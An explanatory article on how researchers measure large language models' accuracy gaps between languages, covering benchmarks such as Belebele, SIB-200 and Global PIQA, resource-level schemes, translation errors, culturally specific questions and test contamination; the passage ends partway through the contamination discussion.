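# Measuring accuracy gaps between languages in large language models

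## What a multilingual accuracy score is

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, work in dozens of languages but far better in some than in others. Researchers measure the difference by giving a model the same test in each language. The model's accuracy in a language is the percentage of questions it answers correctly. Published results usually summarize these percentages in one or two figures.

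*The BELEBELE Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2023) presents a reading test of 900 questions, each about a short passage and with four possible answers. Human translators put the questions and passages into every language covered. One of the models tested was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It answered 90.9% of the questions correctly in English and averaged 47.7% in the other languages.

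A pair of figures like this shows only how often a model that can read a passage in English and answer a question about it can do the same when the whole exercise is in another language. Llama 2 could do so about half the time on average, but few individual languages were close to that average. It scored 84.6 in German and 29.7 in Zulu.

Newer models score much higher, and the gap with English has shrunk for most languages in Belebele but remains very wide for a few. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that picks from fixed options instead of writing text. Jev scored 97.2 in English, and its median across all language versions was 91.1. It scored below 70 in ten of them, including 37.4 in Nigerian Fulfulde.

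### Language variants and their codes

Belebele covers 122 "language variants", which people often shorten to "122 languages". A language variant is a language in one script or regional standard. Belebele has 115 languages if each is counted once regardless of script, because seven of them appear in two scripts. Hindi, Urdu, Bengali, Nepali, Sinhala and Modern Standard Arabic appear in their usual scripts and in Latin letters, and Chinese appears in simplified and traditional characters.

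Even the count of 115 languages depends on a convention. It includes six kinds of Arabic (Egyptian, Moroccan and so on), each with its own code in the international standard for language names. Counting Arabic as one language would give 110.

The codes come from *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the report of a Meta translation project known as NLLB. Each code joins a three-letter abbreviation for the language to a four-letter abbreviation for the script, so English in the Latin script is eng_Latn. Hindi is hin_Deva in the Devanagari script and hin_Latn in the Latin script, and Chinese is zho_Hans in simplified characters and zho_Hant in traditional characters. The codes don't specify a region. Only a separate column in NLLB's list shows that por_Latn means Brazilian Portuguese and spa_Latn means Latin American Spanish.

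Counting scripts separately matters much more for some languages than for others. Llama 2 scored 61.7 on Modern Standard Arabic in Arabic script and 26.8 in Latin letters. The gap between scripts was much smaller for Hindi (52.6 and 49.0) and Chinese (83.7 and 82.0).

### Resource levels

Researchers often group languages by resource level, meaning how much text and labelled data exist for them. Labelled data are examples to which people have attached the right answer, such as reviews marked positive or negative. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) introduced the most common scheme. It sorts nearly 2,500 languages into six classes by the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages, used as a measure of unlabelled text.

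| Class | Their name for it | What exists | Languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Almost nothing | 2,191 | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Wallisian |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Some text, almost no labelled data | 222 | Fijian, Bhojpuri, Navajo |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | A few labelled datasets | 19 | Zulu, Lao, Irish |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Much text, too little labelled data | 28 | Indonesian, Afrikaans, Hebrew |
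| 4 | The Underdogs | Very much text, less labelled data than class 5 | 18 | Russian, Dutch, Korean |
| 5 | The Winners | Plenty of both | 7 | English, Spanish, Japanese |

Class 0 is not a collection of tiny languages only: its members have about a billion speakers between them.

*SIB-200* (Adelani, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a test that asks for the topic of a sentence in 205 languages and dialects. It groups them using Joshi and colleagues' classes, treating classes 0 to 2 as low-resource, class 3 as middle and classes 4 and 5 as high. It leaves 28 of the 205 unclassified because Joshi and colleagues had no data on them.

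NLLB uses a simpler split. A language is low-resource if there are fewer than a million publicly available sentence pairs, each made up of a sentence in that language and its translation into another language on the list. Of NLLB's 204 entries, 150 are low-resource and 54 are high-resource.

The two schemes measure different things and sometimes contradict each other. NLLB marks Zulu and Swahili as high-resource although they are in class 2, and marks Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, as low-resource although it is in class 3. Some placements are odd. For example, *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) gives Slovene as an example of class 0, but NLLB marks it as high-resource and Llama 2 scored 76.7 in it. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues for revising the classes of African languages based on the amount of text in Common Crawl, a public archive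 of web pages.

An average for "high-resource languages" depends on which labels define the group. NLLB's high-resource group includes Zulu, where Llama 2 scored 29.7, while its low-resource group includes Norwegian Bokmål, where Llama 2 scored 81.8. NLLB built its labels for translation work, and they are a poor proxy for how much text in a language a model was trained on. Anyone who reports results by resource level needs to name the labelling scheme.

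### Accuracy and chance level

With 900 questions, each question is worth about 0.11 percentage points, so Llama 2's 90.9% in English corresponds to roughly 818 right answers. Picking at random among four options would give about 225. The accuracy expected from guessing is called the chance level, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two. Llama 2's 24.9% in Nigerian Fulfulde is therefore no evidence of understanding, and its 29.7% in Zulu represents only about 40 more right answers than guessing. Evaluators can rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0, which is called chance correction.

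When a test's answers are unevenly spread, a model can beat random guessing by always giving the most common answer. SIB-200 has seven topics, so random guessing yields about 14%, but a model that always chose science/technology would score 25%, because a quarter of the test sentences are on that topic. A model that writes out its answers can also score below chance, because a reply that matches none of the options counts as wrong. The chat version of Llama 2, for example, scored 21.9 in Kannada.

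Four of Belebele's authors each answered around 30 of the English questions without seeing the answer key, and averaged 97.6. Jev's English score of 97.2 is practically the same, so this test leaves little room for improvement in English. There is no matching human score for the other languages.

### Masked language models and large language models

Tables of multilingual results often include two kinds of model. One kind, the masked language model, learns by filling in words hidden from a text. Bandarkar and colleagues tested three of these, XLM-R, InfoXLM and XLM-V, whose developers trained them on about 100 languages and gave the smaller languages extra emphasis. A masked language model cannot follow a written request. To give it a multiple-choice test, researchers add a component that chooses among the options and then fine-tune the model, adjusting its weights on solved examples of the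 task. The team used about 67,500 English questions from other tests for this step. Testing the fine-tuned model in the remaining languages is called cross-lingual transfer.

A large language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. Researchers prompt it without changing its weights. They either describe the task in words (zero-shot prompting) or put a few solved examples before the question (few-shot prompting). Llama 2's scores come from prompts with five solved examples in English.

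The table shows a few of the scores that Bandarkar and colleagues published for one model of each kind.

| Language variant | Code | Llama 2 70B, prompted | InfoXLM, fine-tuned in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | eng_Latn | 90.9 | 79.3 |
| German | deu_Latn | 84.6 | 75.7 |
| Norwegian Bokmål | nob_Latn | 81.8 | 73.6 |
| Afrikaans | afr_Latn | 75.9 | 72.7 |
| Hindi | hin_Deva | 52.6 | 60.2 |
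| Hindi, Latin letters | hin_Latn | 49.0 | 49.7 |
| Basque | eus_Latn | 34.7 | 66.1 |
| Zulu | zul_Latn | 29.7 | 36.4 |
| Nigerian Fulfulde | fuv_Latn | 24.9 | 27.7 |
| Average of all 122 | | 48.0 | 56.2 |

InfoXLM has 550 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Llama 2. It scores 11.6 points lower than Llama 2 in English but 8.2 points higher on average across languages. In 2023 it was reasonable to conclude, as its testers did, that small masked models trained on a balanced mix of languages understood far more languages than large models trained mostly on English.

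That ranking has not lasted. Deußer and colleagues gave the test to two recent open-weight large language models without solved examples, and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 77.8 and Gemma-4-E4B 68.4. The best average for any masked model in the 2023 study was 60.2, after fine-tuning on training data machine-translated into all the target languages. However, Belebele has been public since 2023, so its questions may be in the newer models' training data, which could have raised their scores.

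### Why scores differ between languages

The most obvious cause of accuracy gaps between languages is the amount of text in each language that a model was trained on. English made up 89.7% of Llama 2's training data. Another 1.9% was in 26 identified languages, and Meta could not assign the remaining 8.4% to any language. More text helps, but with diminishing returns. Adelani and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R separately in each language to recognise the topic of a sentence, then compared its accuracy with the amount of text in that language in XLM-R's original training data. A tenth of a gigabyte was enough for more than 80% accuracy in almost every language, and above one gigabyte the scores levelled off. Recognising topics is easy, though, and harder tasks may well need more text.

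A model can also transfer what it has learned from one language to another, especially between languages with similar words, grammar or script. Llama 2 scored 75.9 in Afrikaans and 34.7 in Basque, although both use the Latin alphabet and Basque is in the higher resource class (4, against 3 for Afrikaans). Transfer may explain the gap, because Afrikaans is closely related to Dutch, in which Llama 2 scored 82.2, while Basque has no known living relatives. The Basque questions are unlikely to be the cause, since InfoXLM scored 66.1 on them. But this comparison is only suggestive, because collections labelled as one language routinely contain text in another. Bandarkar and colleagues found the effects of training text and transfer hard to separate for this reason.

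The tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary before the model processes it, can also affect the score. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 pieces. Its tokenizer breaks any character missing from that vocabulary into bytes, three for a single Kannada letter, so the model has to work with long strings of fragments that mean little on their own. XLM-R and XLM-V allow a fairly direct comparison of vocabulary sizes because they share an architecture and a training collection but have vocabularies of about 250,000 and 902,000 pieces. After fine-tuning in English, XLM-R averaged 54.0 on Belebele and XLM-V 55.6, but in Haitian Creole XLM-R scored 35.2 and XLM-V 57.1.

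The extreme case is a script the tokenizer does not cover at all. In N'Ko, a West African script, XLM-R scored 23.2 on SIB-200 even after fine-tuning on N'Ko sentences. A much simpler classifier, trained from scratch on the same sentences, scored 70.3. So the task was feasible in N'Ko, but XLM-R could not usefully process the text. When Adelani and colleagues added pieces for the missing scripts to a related model's vocabulary and trained it further, the score rose to 40.5.

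But script only partly explains low scores. Most of Llama 2's lowest scores in the table above are for languages in the Latin alphabet, and Deußer and colleagues also found that the weakest languages common to Belebele and SIB-200 were low-resource ones in Latin script. A score can also be low because of the test rather than the model, if a translation is poor or has made the questions harder.

### The three usual summaries

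The average score across all variants, each weighted equally, is 48.0 for Llama 2 with English included and 47.7 without it. A share above a threshold is the percentage of variants in which a model reaches a fixed score. Llama 2 reached 50 in 38.5% of variants (47 of 122) and 70 in 26.2% (32). A per-language table lists every score separately, as the extract above does for nine variants.

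## Choosing the languages and the test set

An average or a share above a threshold depends on which languages are included and which questions the model answers. Evaluators usually choose both by picking an existing test. To cover a hundred or more languages, test builders have had people translate an English test, asked speakers of each language to write new questions, or used machine translation.

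### Translating one English test

Belebele and SIB-200 use text from FLORES-200, a collection of English sentences professionally translated into about 200 languages to test translation systems. The sentences come from Wikinews, Wikijunior (reference books for children) and Wikivoyage (a travel guide).

Bandarkar and colleagues built Belebele from 488 FLORES-200 passages, which average 79 words in English. Annotators at a language-services company wrote the questions in English. The team preferred multiple choice to the usual alternatives because it seemed fairest across languages. Marking the answer inside the passage is harder in some languages than in others because of differences in word endings, and yes-or-no questions are easier to answer from general knowledge alone.

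According to one passage, most insects can fold back their wings, which gives them more small places to hide. The question is what folding the wings increases. The wrong answers are food supply, finding mates and flight speed. The passage also mentions food, mates and flying, so a reader has to work out which answer follows from folding the wings.

The writing took five rounds, with feedback from the team after each. Programs checked every question for shortcuts, such as overlapping words that gave away the answer without the passage. In the last round the team threw out about 20% of the questions. It then trained a simple "bag of words" classifier, which looks at which words occur but ignores their order. This classifier answered 28% of the final questions correctly, barely above chance (25%). On MCTest, an older English reading test, the same method reached 44%. Matching words therefore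 helps a model very little on Belebele, at least in English.

Translators then put the questions and answers into the other languages without machine translation, matching their wording to the existing FLORES translation of each passage. A second person proofread the result. Matching can make the language stiffer, an effect known as translationese, but the team accepted this because a question whose wording doesn't match its passage could be harder in one language than in another. FLORES had no Latin-letter versions of Hindi and four other South Asian languages, so annotators respelled the text with help from a transliteration program.

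Adelani and colleagues built SIB-200 without any new translation. Four of them, all native English speakers, each assigned a topic to every one of the 2,009 public English sentences in FLORES-200. At up to a minute a sentence, this took about 33 hours per person. FLORES-200 has the same sentences in the other 204 languages and dialects, so the team reused the English labels for those.

The topic of a sentence is less clear-cut than the answer to a question about a passage. The annotators' agreement on topics had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For a sentence about the heart pumping blood, two annotators chose science and two chose health. The lead annotator settled 314 conflicts. The team then dropped sentences with no clear topic and topics with 80 sentences or fewer, and merged science with technology. It also removed "nature",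 which overlapped with other topics and made the team's classifiers less accurate.

SIB-200 has 1,004 sentences on seven topics: 701 for training, 99 for development and 204 for testing. It leaves out a topic that models found hard, which makes the test easier, so a score of 85 means little on its own. Comparisons between languages are less affected, because every language has the same sentences and labels.

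The main reason to translate one test is that the scores are comparable. If the Zulu and German tests have the same 900 questions, a lower score in Zulu can't be because Zulu authors wrote harder ones, although a poor translation could still cause it. The drawback is that every version covers the subjects of the English original.

Another drawback of relying on FLORES is that several tasks may share its sentences. *mSTEB* (Beyene, Verma and colleagues, 2025) combines existing speech and text tests and includes only human-made data. Four of its five text tasks (language identification, topic classification, reading comprehension and translation) are built on FLORES-200 sentences. Good scores on all four are therefore not independent evidence about a language, and a weak FLORES translation could lower several of them at once.

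The fifth task, Global NLI, combines older tests of whether one sentence follows from another. It has 600 items in each of 59 languages, but only 33 of the languages share the same items, so an evaluator has to check which languages are parallel even within a single test.

### Writing questions in each language

*Global PIQA* (2025) is a test of everyday knowledge, with most questions written by speakers directly in their own languages. It is based on PIQA, an English test in which each item gives a goal and two possible ways to reach it. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries contributed in return for co-authorship. The current version covers 141 language varieties, while an earlier one, with 335 contributors, covered 116, so scores from different versions may not cover the same languages.

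Each group of authors wrote at least 100 items that an average native speaker would probably get right. The organisers encouraged them to draw on local food, objects, customs and folklore, and to make the two answers as similar as possible while keeping one clearly wrong. Of 146 groups, 128 drafted everything by hand. Another 16 started from drafts by language models and had to discard many of them. The two groups that reported figures kept 14.6% and 22.0% of these drafts.

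The organisers removed items that were off-task or too easy, then sampled 100 per variety, taking culturally specific ones first. This part of the test covers 136 varieties, or 113 languages if regional standards and scripts aren't counted separately. By the organisers' criteria, 59.9% of the items are culturally specific, for example because they name a local dish or the right answer depends on the region. Items written by native speakers can still contain mistakes, and in a final check the authors changed 7.3% of the items in the original language.

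These items can show how well a model handles everyday knowledge in Tamil, but they can't meaningfully measure the gap with English, because the Tamil and English items are different. The organisers noticed large differences in difficulty between languages. The scores are also coarse, since each of the 100 items is worth one percentage point and guessing yields 50%.

To compare languages directly, the project added a parallel test set. Two native English speakers wrote 109 questions with four answers each, avoiding local references as far as they could. Google's Gemini models translated them into 131 varieties, and native speakers corrected the translations, changing 12.9% of the characters on average. The organisers later also tested Gemini models on these questions, and the wording might suit those models slightly better than others because Gemini produced the first translations.

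Some questions did not work in translation. One depended on the difference between melting and dissolving sugar, but at least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for both. The organisers dropped six questions from every language, leaving 103. They dropped two more, about compass directions, from Ekpeye, a Nigerian language that has no terms for north, south, east and west.

A model can also generate questions from text in each language. *MultiWikiQA* (2026) applies this method to Wikipedia articles in more than 300 languages. Each answer appears word for word in the article, and the questions are rephrased to make the answers harder to find by matching words. In a survey of 156 people covering 30 of the languages, the average fluency rating for each of them was above "mostly natural". The survey did not cover the other languages, which make up about nine-tenths of the total.

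### Machine translation

Machine translation is the cheapest way to extend a test, provided that the scores stay close to those on a human translation. Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, checked this on four existing tasks:

- XNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.
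- PAWS-X asks whether two sentences mean the same thing.
- XCOPA asks which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of a third.
- XStoryCloze asks which of two endings fits a short story.

One team translated four tasks into 198 languages with a 3.3-billion-parameter model from the NLLB project. Each task already had human translations in a handful of languages, so the team compared scores on the human and machine translations in the 25 languages that had both. It tested XLM-R after fine-tuning it in English, and gave zero-shot prompts to two multilingual large language models, BLOOMZ and Aya-101.

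On average, the two versions gave similar results. The paper gives the average difference as under 1.5 points in one place and about 2.6 in another. The 108 pairs of scores it prints differ by 2.0 points on average, ignoring direction. The ranking of languages was also fairly stable, with rank correlations from 0.77 to 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. Agreement was closest for Aya-101 on a simplified, two-answer version of XNLI, where the two scores differed by no more than a point in any language.

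Switching from human to machine translations of XCOPA barely changed XLM-R's average across 11 languages, from 66.3 to 66.5, but it changed the scores for some single languages much more. The score fell from 66 to 58 in Swahili and rose from 49 to 59 in Quechua. XCOPA questions have two options, so guessing would score about 50. XLM-R therefore seemed to be guessing in Quechua on the human translations but to have some understanding on the machine translations.

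The effect also depended on the model. On XStoryCloze, switching to machine translation lowered XLM-R's average from 80.2 to 80.1 and Aya-101's from 92.1 to 87.4, although both models received the same translations. An evaluator therefore can't correct for machine translation by subtracting a fixed amount.

The team had another language model, Gemma 3 27B, flag translation errors, and then removed every item with more than two major ones. It reports that this narrowed the difference between the versions in most cases, but in its own table, the filter narrowed the difference for Aya-101 in only 12 of 35 comparisons. It widened the difference in 4 and left 19 unchanged, although many of those 19 had no difference to begin with.

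The bigger problem is that the comparison covers only languages with a human translation, most of which have plenty of text, and leaves out the other 173 or so. The translation model is also weaker where the extra tests would be most useful. Its overlap with human translations, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged 52.5 in languages that made up a large part of XLM-R's training data and 40.3 in languages that XLM-R had never seen. The study supports using machine translation for averages over well-resourced languages, but it is much weaker evidence that the score from a machine-translated test is right for a single low-resource language.

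Some tests are poorly suited to this method. Rajaee and colleagues found that the NLLB model tends to skip sentences when it translates a whole paragraph, so they translated one sentence at a time. The model also tends to add invented material to names, dates and other short phrases. It would probably do the same to a test like Belebele, whose answers average about four words in English.

### How the choice of languages changes an average

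Rajaee and colleagues also used their translations to measure selection effects, which are changes in a result caused only by the choice of languages. They kept the model and the machine-translated test the same. On XNLI, XLM-R averaged 80.5 over the languages of the original test and 72.4 over the full list. On PAWS-X, its average fell from 89.5 to 85.3.

The high-resource average on XNLI hardly changed, going from 82.2 to 81.5. Most of the fall came from a change in the mix of languages. Of the 196 languages on XLM-R's full list, 136 made up less than 0.1% of its training data or were missing from it.

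The choice of languages also affects averages within the low-resource group. On XStoryCloze, BLOOMZ averaged 79.4 in the low-resource languages of the original test but 64.5 in all the low-resource languages on the longer list. This gap of 14.9 points is larger than the maximum of 8.7 given in the paper's text. The gap suggests that the low-resource languages included in well-known tests are often the ones models handle best. For Aya-101, however, the low-resource average rose on two of three tasks when the list grew.

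Suppose a model scores 92, 90, 88, 85, 80, 74, 66, 52, 34 and 29 in ten languages.

| Languages included | Average | Share at 70 or above | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 69.0 | 60% | 29 |
| Without the two weakest | 78.4 | 75% | 52 |
| Without the four weakest | 84.8 | 100% | 74 |

The model is the same in every row, but its average rises by almost 16 points. The choice of languages can also reverse a ranking. A second model that scores 75 in all ten languages beats the first on the full list, by 75.0 to 69.0, but the first model wins by 78.4 to 75.0 if an evaluator leaves out its two weakest languages.

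Evaluators often have good reasons to leave out languages. For each model, Rajaee and colleagues excluded languages whose scripts were absent from its training data, which left 168 languages for BLOOMZ and 198 for Aya-101. They weren't trying to rank the models, but a reader who compared the two averages would be comparing results from different sets of languages. To rank models fairly, an evaluator has to average over the languages on which all of them were tested, and should name any language left out and give the reason.

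### What the existing tests cover

Languages without a test are missing from every average. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audits 51 multilingual benchmarks to see which languages have tests and what kind. Because many benchmarks are collections of older material, the paper counts the 242 datasets inside them, which cover 219 languages. A language model extracted each dataset's details from the papers, and people verified them.

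Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in 19 or more datasets, while many languages appear in only one. For those languages, researchers cannot check a score against another dataset. The audit's abstract puts the share of single-dataset languages at 36%. Its main text gives "48 of 219 languages (37%)", but 48 of 219 is 22%. Either the count or the percentage must be wrong, so the safest reading is that between a fifth and just over a third of the languages have a single dataset. Readers can get an exact figure by recounting from the audit's public dashboard.

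The languages are also spread unevenly across regions. Sub-Saharan Africa has 62 of the languages, Europe 45 and South Asia 43. The Americas have 14 and Oceania 2, although people in Oceania speak more than 1,400 languages.

The team also counted every pairing of a dataset with a language it covers. Of these pairs, 56% consist of text translated from English, 36% of text originally written in the language and 8% of partly adapted text. Of the datasets themselves, 35% are translations and 53% are original. The figures differ because a translated dataset covers, on average, more than twice as many languages as an original one. The share of original text is lowest for languages in Joshi and colleagues' class 0, at about 20%.

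Low-resource languages also have tests for fewer kinds of task. Of the audit's 15 task types, a typical class 5 language has tests for 14, while languages in classes 0 to 2 usually have tests for one to three. In class 0, translation accounts for 29% of the dataset-language pairs and sentiment or other classification for another 25%. Coding, safety and instruction following account for about 1% each. When a developer reports that a model supports such a language, the evidence may be a single test of translation or topic classification.

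These figures may somewhat overstate the scarcity. The list of 51 benchmarks includes Belebele but not SIB-200 or *Global PIQA* as separate entries, and either could give some languages a second dataset. Each adds only one kind of test, so including them would not widen the range of tasks much.

### Breadth or validity

Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that test builders have to trade breadth against validity, meaning how well a test measures what people need from a model in their own language. In their audit, the datasets with the most languages relied most on translation and had the least local content. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), cited in *Global PIQA*, found that tests made or adapted for a particular language agree more closely with human judgements of model quality than translated tests do.

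*Global PIQA* is a partial exception to this trade-off, with native items in 136 varieties. To get them, its organisers had to recruit hundreds of volunteers, accept only 100 items per variety and give up direct comparison between languages. The table compares its two parts with the other tests.

| Test | Language varieties | Test items in each | Options | Origin of the items | Same items in every language |
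|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 122 | 900 | 4 | Written in English, translated by people | Yes |
| SIB-200 | 205 | 204 | 7 | Labelled in English, translated by people | Yes |
| Global NLI | 59 | 600 | 3 | Existing tests, some translated by people and some native | In 33 of 59 |
| *Global PIQA*, native | 136 | 100 | 2 | Written in each language | No |
| *Global PIQA*, parallel | 131 | 103 (101 in Ekpeye) | 4 | Translated by machine, corrected by people | Yes |

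Measuring a gap to English requires a parallel test. Of the parallel tests discussed here, Belebele has the most items, while SIB-200 covers more languages but has an easier task. Native questions are better for deciding whether a model is good enough for people in one country, although their scores can't be compared with English scores. The two kinds also work well together. If a model does well on the parallel part of *Global PIQA* in some language but poorly on the native part, it may understand the language and lack local knowledge, or the native items may be harder.

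Adding languages does not always improve a test. *Global PIQA* advises working with speakers of a language to decide whether and how a test should include it. If no human-made test exists, a machine-translated one can give a first impression, but evaluators should report its scores separately and name the translation system.

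## Checking that the test is equally hard in every language

An accuracy gap between two languages reflects a difference in the model's ability only if the questions are equally hard in both languages and the model hasn't seen them in either. Parallel test sets, which ask the same questions in each language, do much to equalize difficulty, but a mistranslation can still make a question harder, or impossible, in one language. Test questions may also end up in the training data in some languages and not in others.

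### Translation errors

Belebele takes its passages from FLORES-200, along with any mistakes in them. The annotators who translated the questions for Bandarkar and colleagues noticed a fair number of mistakes, especially in low-resource languages. Some were probably differences of style or dialect, but many were not. The team left the passages unchanged and worked out with the translation company how to word each affected question.

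Reviewers had already checked the quality of FLORES, scoring each language from 0 to 100 based on the errors they found, with a pass mark of 90 (*The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*, 2021). They read a 20% sample of the sentences, according to *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (2024). The process for FLORES-200 was more thorough, but the most common errors the *No Language Left Behind* team found were still mistranslations and unnatural phrasing.

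Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, had one native speaker of each of four languages recheck 50 sentences from the current version of FLORES. An error counted as critical if it made the sentence incomprehensible or lost its main point.

| Language | Correct sentences (of 50) | Sentences with critical errors | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76 |
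| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 70 |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64 |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 40 |

In one English sentence, the police ask protesters to move back on to the pavement because traffic is building up. In the Jinghpaw version, they tell people to organise the houses that blocked the way. Nobody could use that translation to answer a question about why the protesters had to move.

These quality scores are not directly comparable with the original pass mark of 90, because Taguchi and colleagues could not find the original formula and devised their own. A second formula they devised gave Asante Twi a score of 94. Each language had one reviewer, so personal preference also affects the scores. The South Azerbaijani reviewer found spelling errors in 29 sentences, but many of these were a missing invisible character that separates letters, and usage of that character varies. The Jinghpaw result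 is too poor for personal preference to explain.

### How many points the errors cost

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) estimates how translation errors affect models' scores. The researchers used English exam questions and maths problems that the translation service DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. They had language models mark the translation errors, then compared eight models' results on questions with and without errors. They adjusted for whether a model could answer the English original and for flaws in the original.

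Models were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer a question correctly if its translation contained at least one error. In one Slovene problem, for instance, the translation changed feet to metres, so the calculation no longer worked. GPT-5.2, whose error markings agreed best with those of professional translators, found errors in 63% of the questions. If each of these questions is 6.76 points less likely to be answered correctly, the overall score falls by about 4.3 points. This estimate is rough because GPT-5.2 agreed only partly with the translators, and questions that are hard to translate may be harder to answer even when translated correctly.

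Removing the estimated effect of the errors barely changed the ranking of the eight models. A test with flawed translations can therefore still show which model is better, even while overstating every model's accuracy gap with English. Such a test is less reliable for ranking languages, since some translations have more errors than others.

In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) traced the causes of a suspicious gap in scores on MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems that professionals translated from English into ten languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6 in English, 95.2 in Swahili and only 80.0 in French. Other models also did badly in French. Because far more text exists in French than in Swahili, these results suggested that the test itself might be at fault.

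The program that marked the answers caused part of the problem. It treated a point as a decimal sign, so a French reply of 2.000, meaning two thousand, counted as 2. The translations also had errors. In German, a question about how many girls were not in the girl scouts left out the word "not", and "5 less" became "5 times less".

The table shows the gap to English before and after each repair, for GPT-5 in French and for a smaller open-weight model in Swahili.

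| Questions | Marking program | GPT-5, French | GPT-OSS-20B, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 17.6 | 22.0 |
| Original | Improved | 7.6 | 21.2 |
| Corrected | Original | 11.6 | 20.0 |
| Corrected | Improved | 1.2 | 18.4 |

GPT-5's gap shrank to three questions out of 250. Most of the smaller model's gap remained, so it probably reflects a real weakness in Swahili.

However, the correction method may have made the gaps look too small. When most of the strong models failed a translated question, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslate it, and repeated this or reworded the English until models could solve it. This raises strong models' scores even if the first translation was accurate and the question was just hard. GPT-5's true gap in French is therefore probably between 1.2 and 7.6 points.

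Translation can also make a question easier. An English sentence may leave open whether "it" means a trophy or a suitcase, but French has to use a masculine pronoun for one and a feminine for the other. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes how such gender markers can reveal the answer when a translator translates the question and the options separately. It also documents errors from separate translation in existing versions of well-known tests, including Global MMLU.

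Even a correct translation can read unnaturally. The Japanese sentences in FLORES use a polite style typical of speech, although many come from written news. Jinghpaw has no native word for spring, because its speakers live in a region without four seasons. Bandarkar and colleagues warn that a perfect translation often doesn't exist, so scores in other languages may not be directly comparable with scores in English.

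### Questions that depend on one culture

MMLU is a widely used English test of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) extends it to 42 languages, including English. Professionals translated or edited the questions in 14 languages, and volunteers did so in another 11. The other 16 have only machine translations.

Professionals changed 38.5% of the machine translations in the set chosen for review, and volunteers changed 17.7%. The team thinks the difference reflects the time and money available, not the quality of the translations. If so, the languages that volunteers edited probably have more errors left.

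The team also compared models' results on human and machine translations and found notable differences in both high- and low-resource languages. It considers human translation essential, especially for low-resource languages. Rajaee and colleagues found that machine translation hardly changed average scores but sometimes changed the scores for individual languages, so the two results are compatible.

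Even a well-translated question can be harder in one language than in another. One MMLU question is about voting behaviour in the United States, which probably comes up much less in Yoruba text than in English text. A low score in Yoruba on questions like this could mean that the model can't read the question, or that it can't apply in Yoruba what it learned in English.

Two hundred annotators reviewed 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each subject. They marked 28% as culturally sensitive, meaning that the answer requires knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the sensitive questions with a culture label, 86.5% were about Western culture. In the humanities, 68% of questions were sensitive, compared with about 3% in science, technology and mathematics.

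Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models in each language, first on the whole sample and then on the sensitive and neutral questions separately. They report an average shift of 7.3 positions on the sensitive questions and 3.7 on the neutral ones. Their table of individual shifts shows that these figures add up the moves of all 14 models, so the average model moved about half a place on sensitive questions and a quarter of a place on neutral ones. Some models moved further. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, dropped three places on the sensitive questions in Chinese, French, German, Hindi and Spanish.

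The sizes of the two groups explain part of the difference. Neutral questions make up nearly three quarters of the sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the overall ranking. Sensitive questions number only about 800, so chance affects the ranking based on them more.

The mix of subjects also affects scores. On the full test, models scored higher on sensitive questions, probably because most of these come from the humanities and social sciences, where models do well. In a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind per language, models scored lower on the sensitive ones. Singh and colleagues recommend reporting the two groups separately, which takes no extra work once the questions are labeled.

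### The missing human ceiling

Four of Belebele's authors averaged 97.6 on a small sample of its questions in English, and this is the only human score on the test. Bandarkar and colleagues estimate that the four would score between 93.1 and 99.5 on all 900 questions. People who helped design a test may also do better on it than other readers. The team writes that fluent speakers of each language can answer all the questions, but cites only this English result as evidence.

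Without a human score in the other language, it's hard to tell how much of a gap comes from the test. Suppose a model scores 95 in English and 65 in another language, and people score 97 in English. If native readers of the other version also score 97, the translation probably didn't cause the 30-point gap. If they score 75 because some passages make no sense, as many as 22 of the 30 points could come from the test.

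A low human score in a low-resource language may reflect the participants' lack of reading practice rather than a harder test. Many people who speak such a language at home went to school in another one and rarely read in their own. Evaluators should therefore recruit people who read the language regularly.

### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination can distort a gap in either direction. If a model was trained on the English questions but not the Zulu ones, its English score is too high and the gap looks too wide. If it was trained on both, the gap may look too narrow. Training on an English test can also inflate scores on translations of it, according to earlier work cited by Uppadhyay and colleagues.

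In their audit, Uppadhyay and colleagues used two methods to detect contamination without access to the training data. The first compares a model's performance on the original questions with its performance on nine paraphrases of each question, written by another language model, Qwen-3.5 397B. A model that has never seen the test should do about equally well on both. If a model does better on the originals by more than chance would explain, the team counts the test as contaminated for that model in that language.

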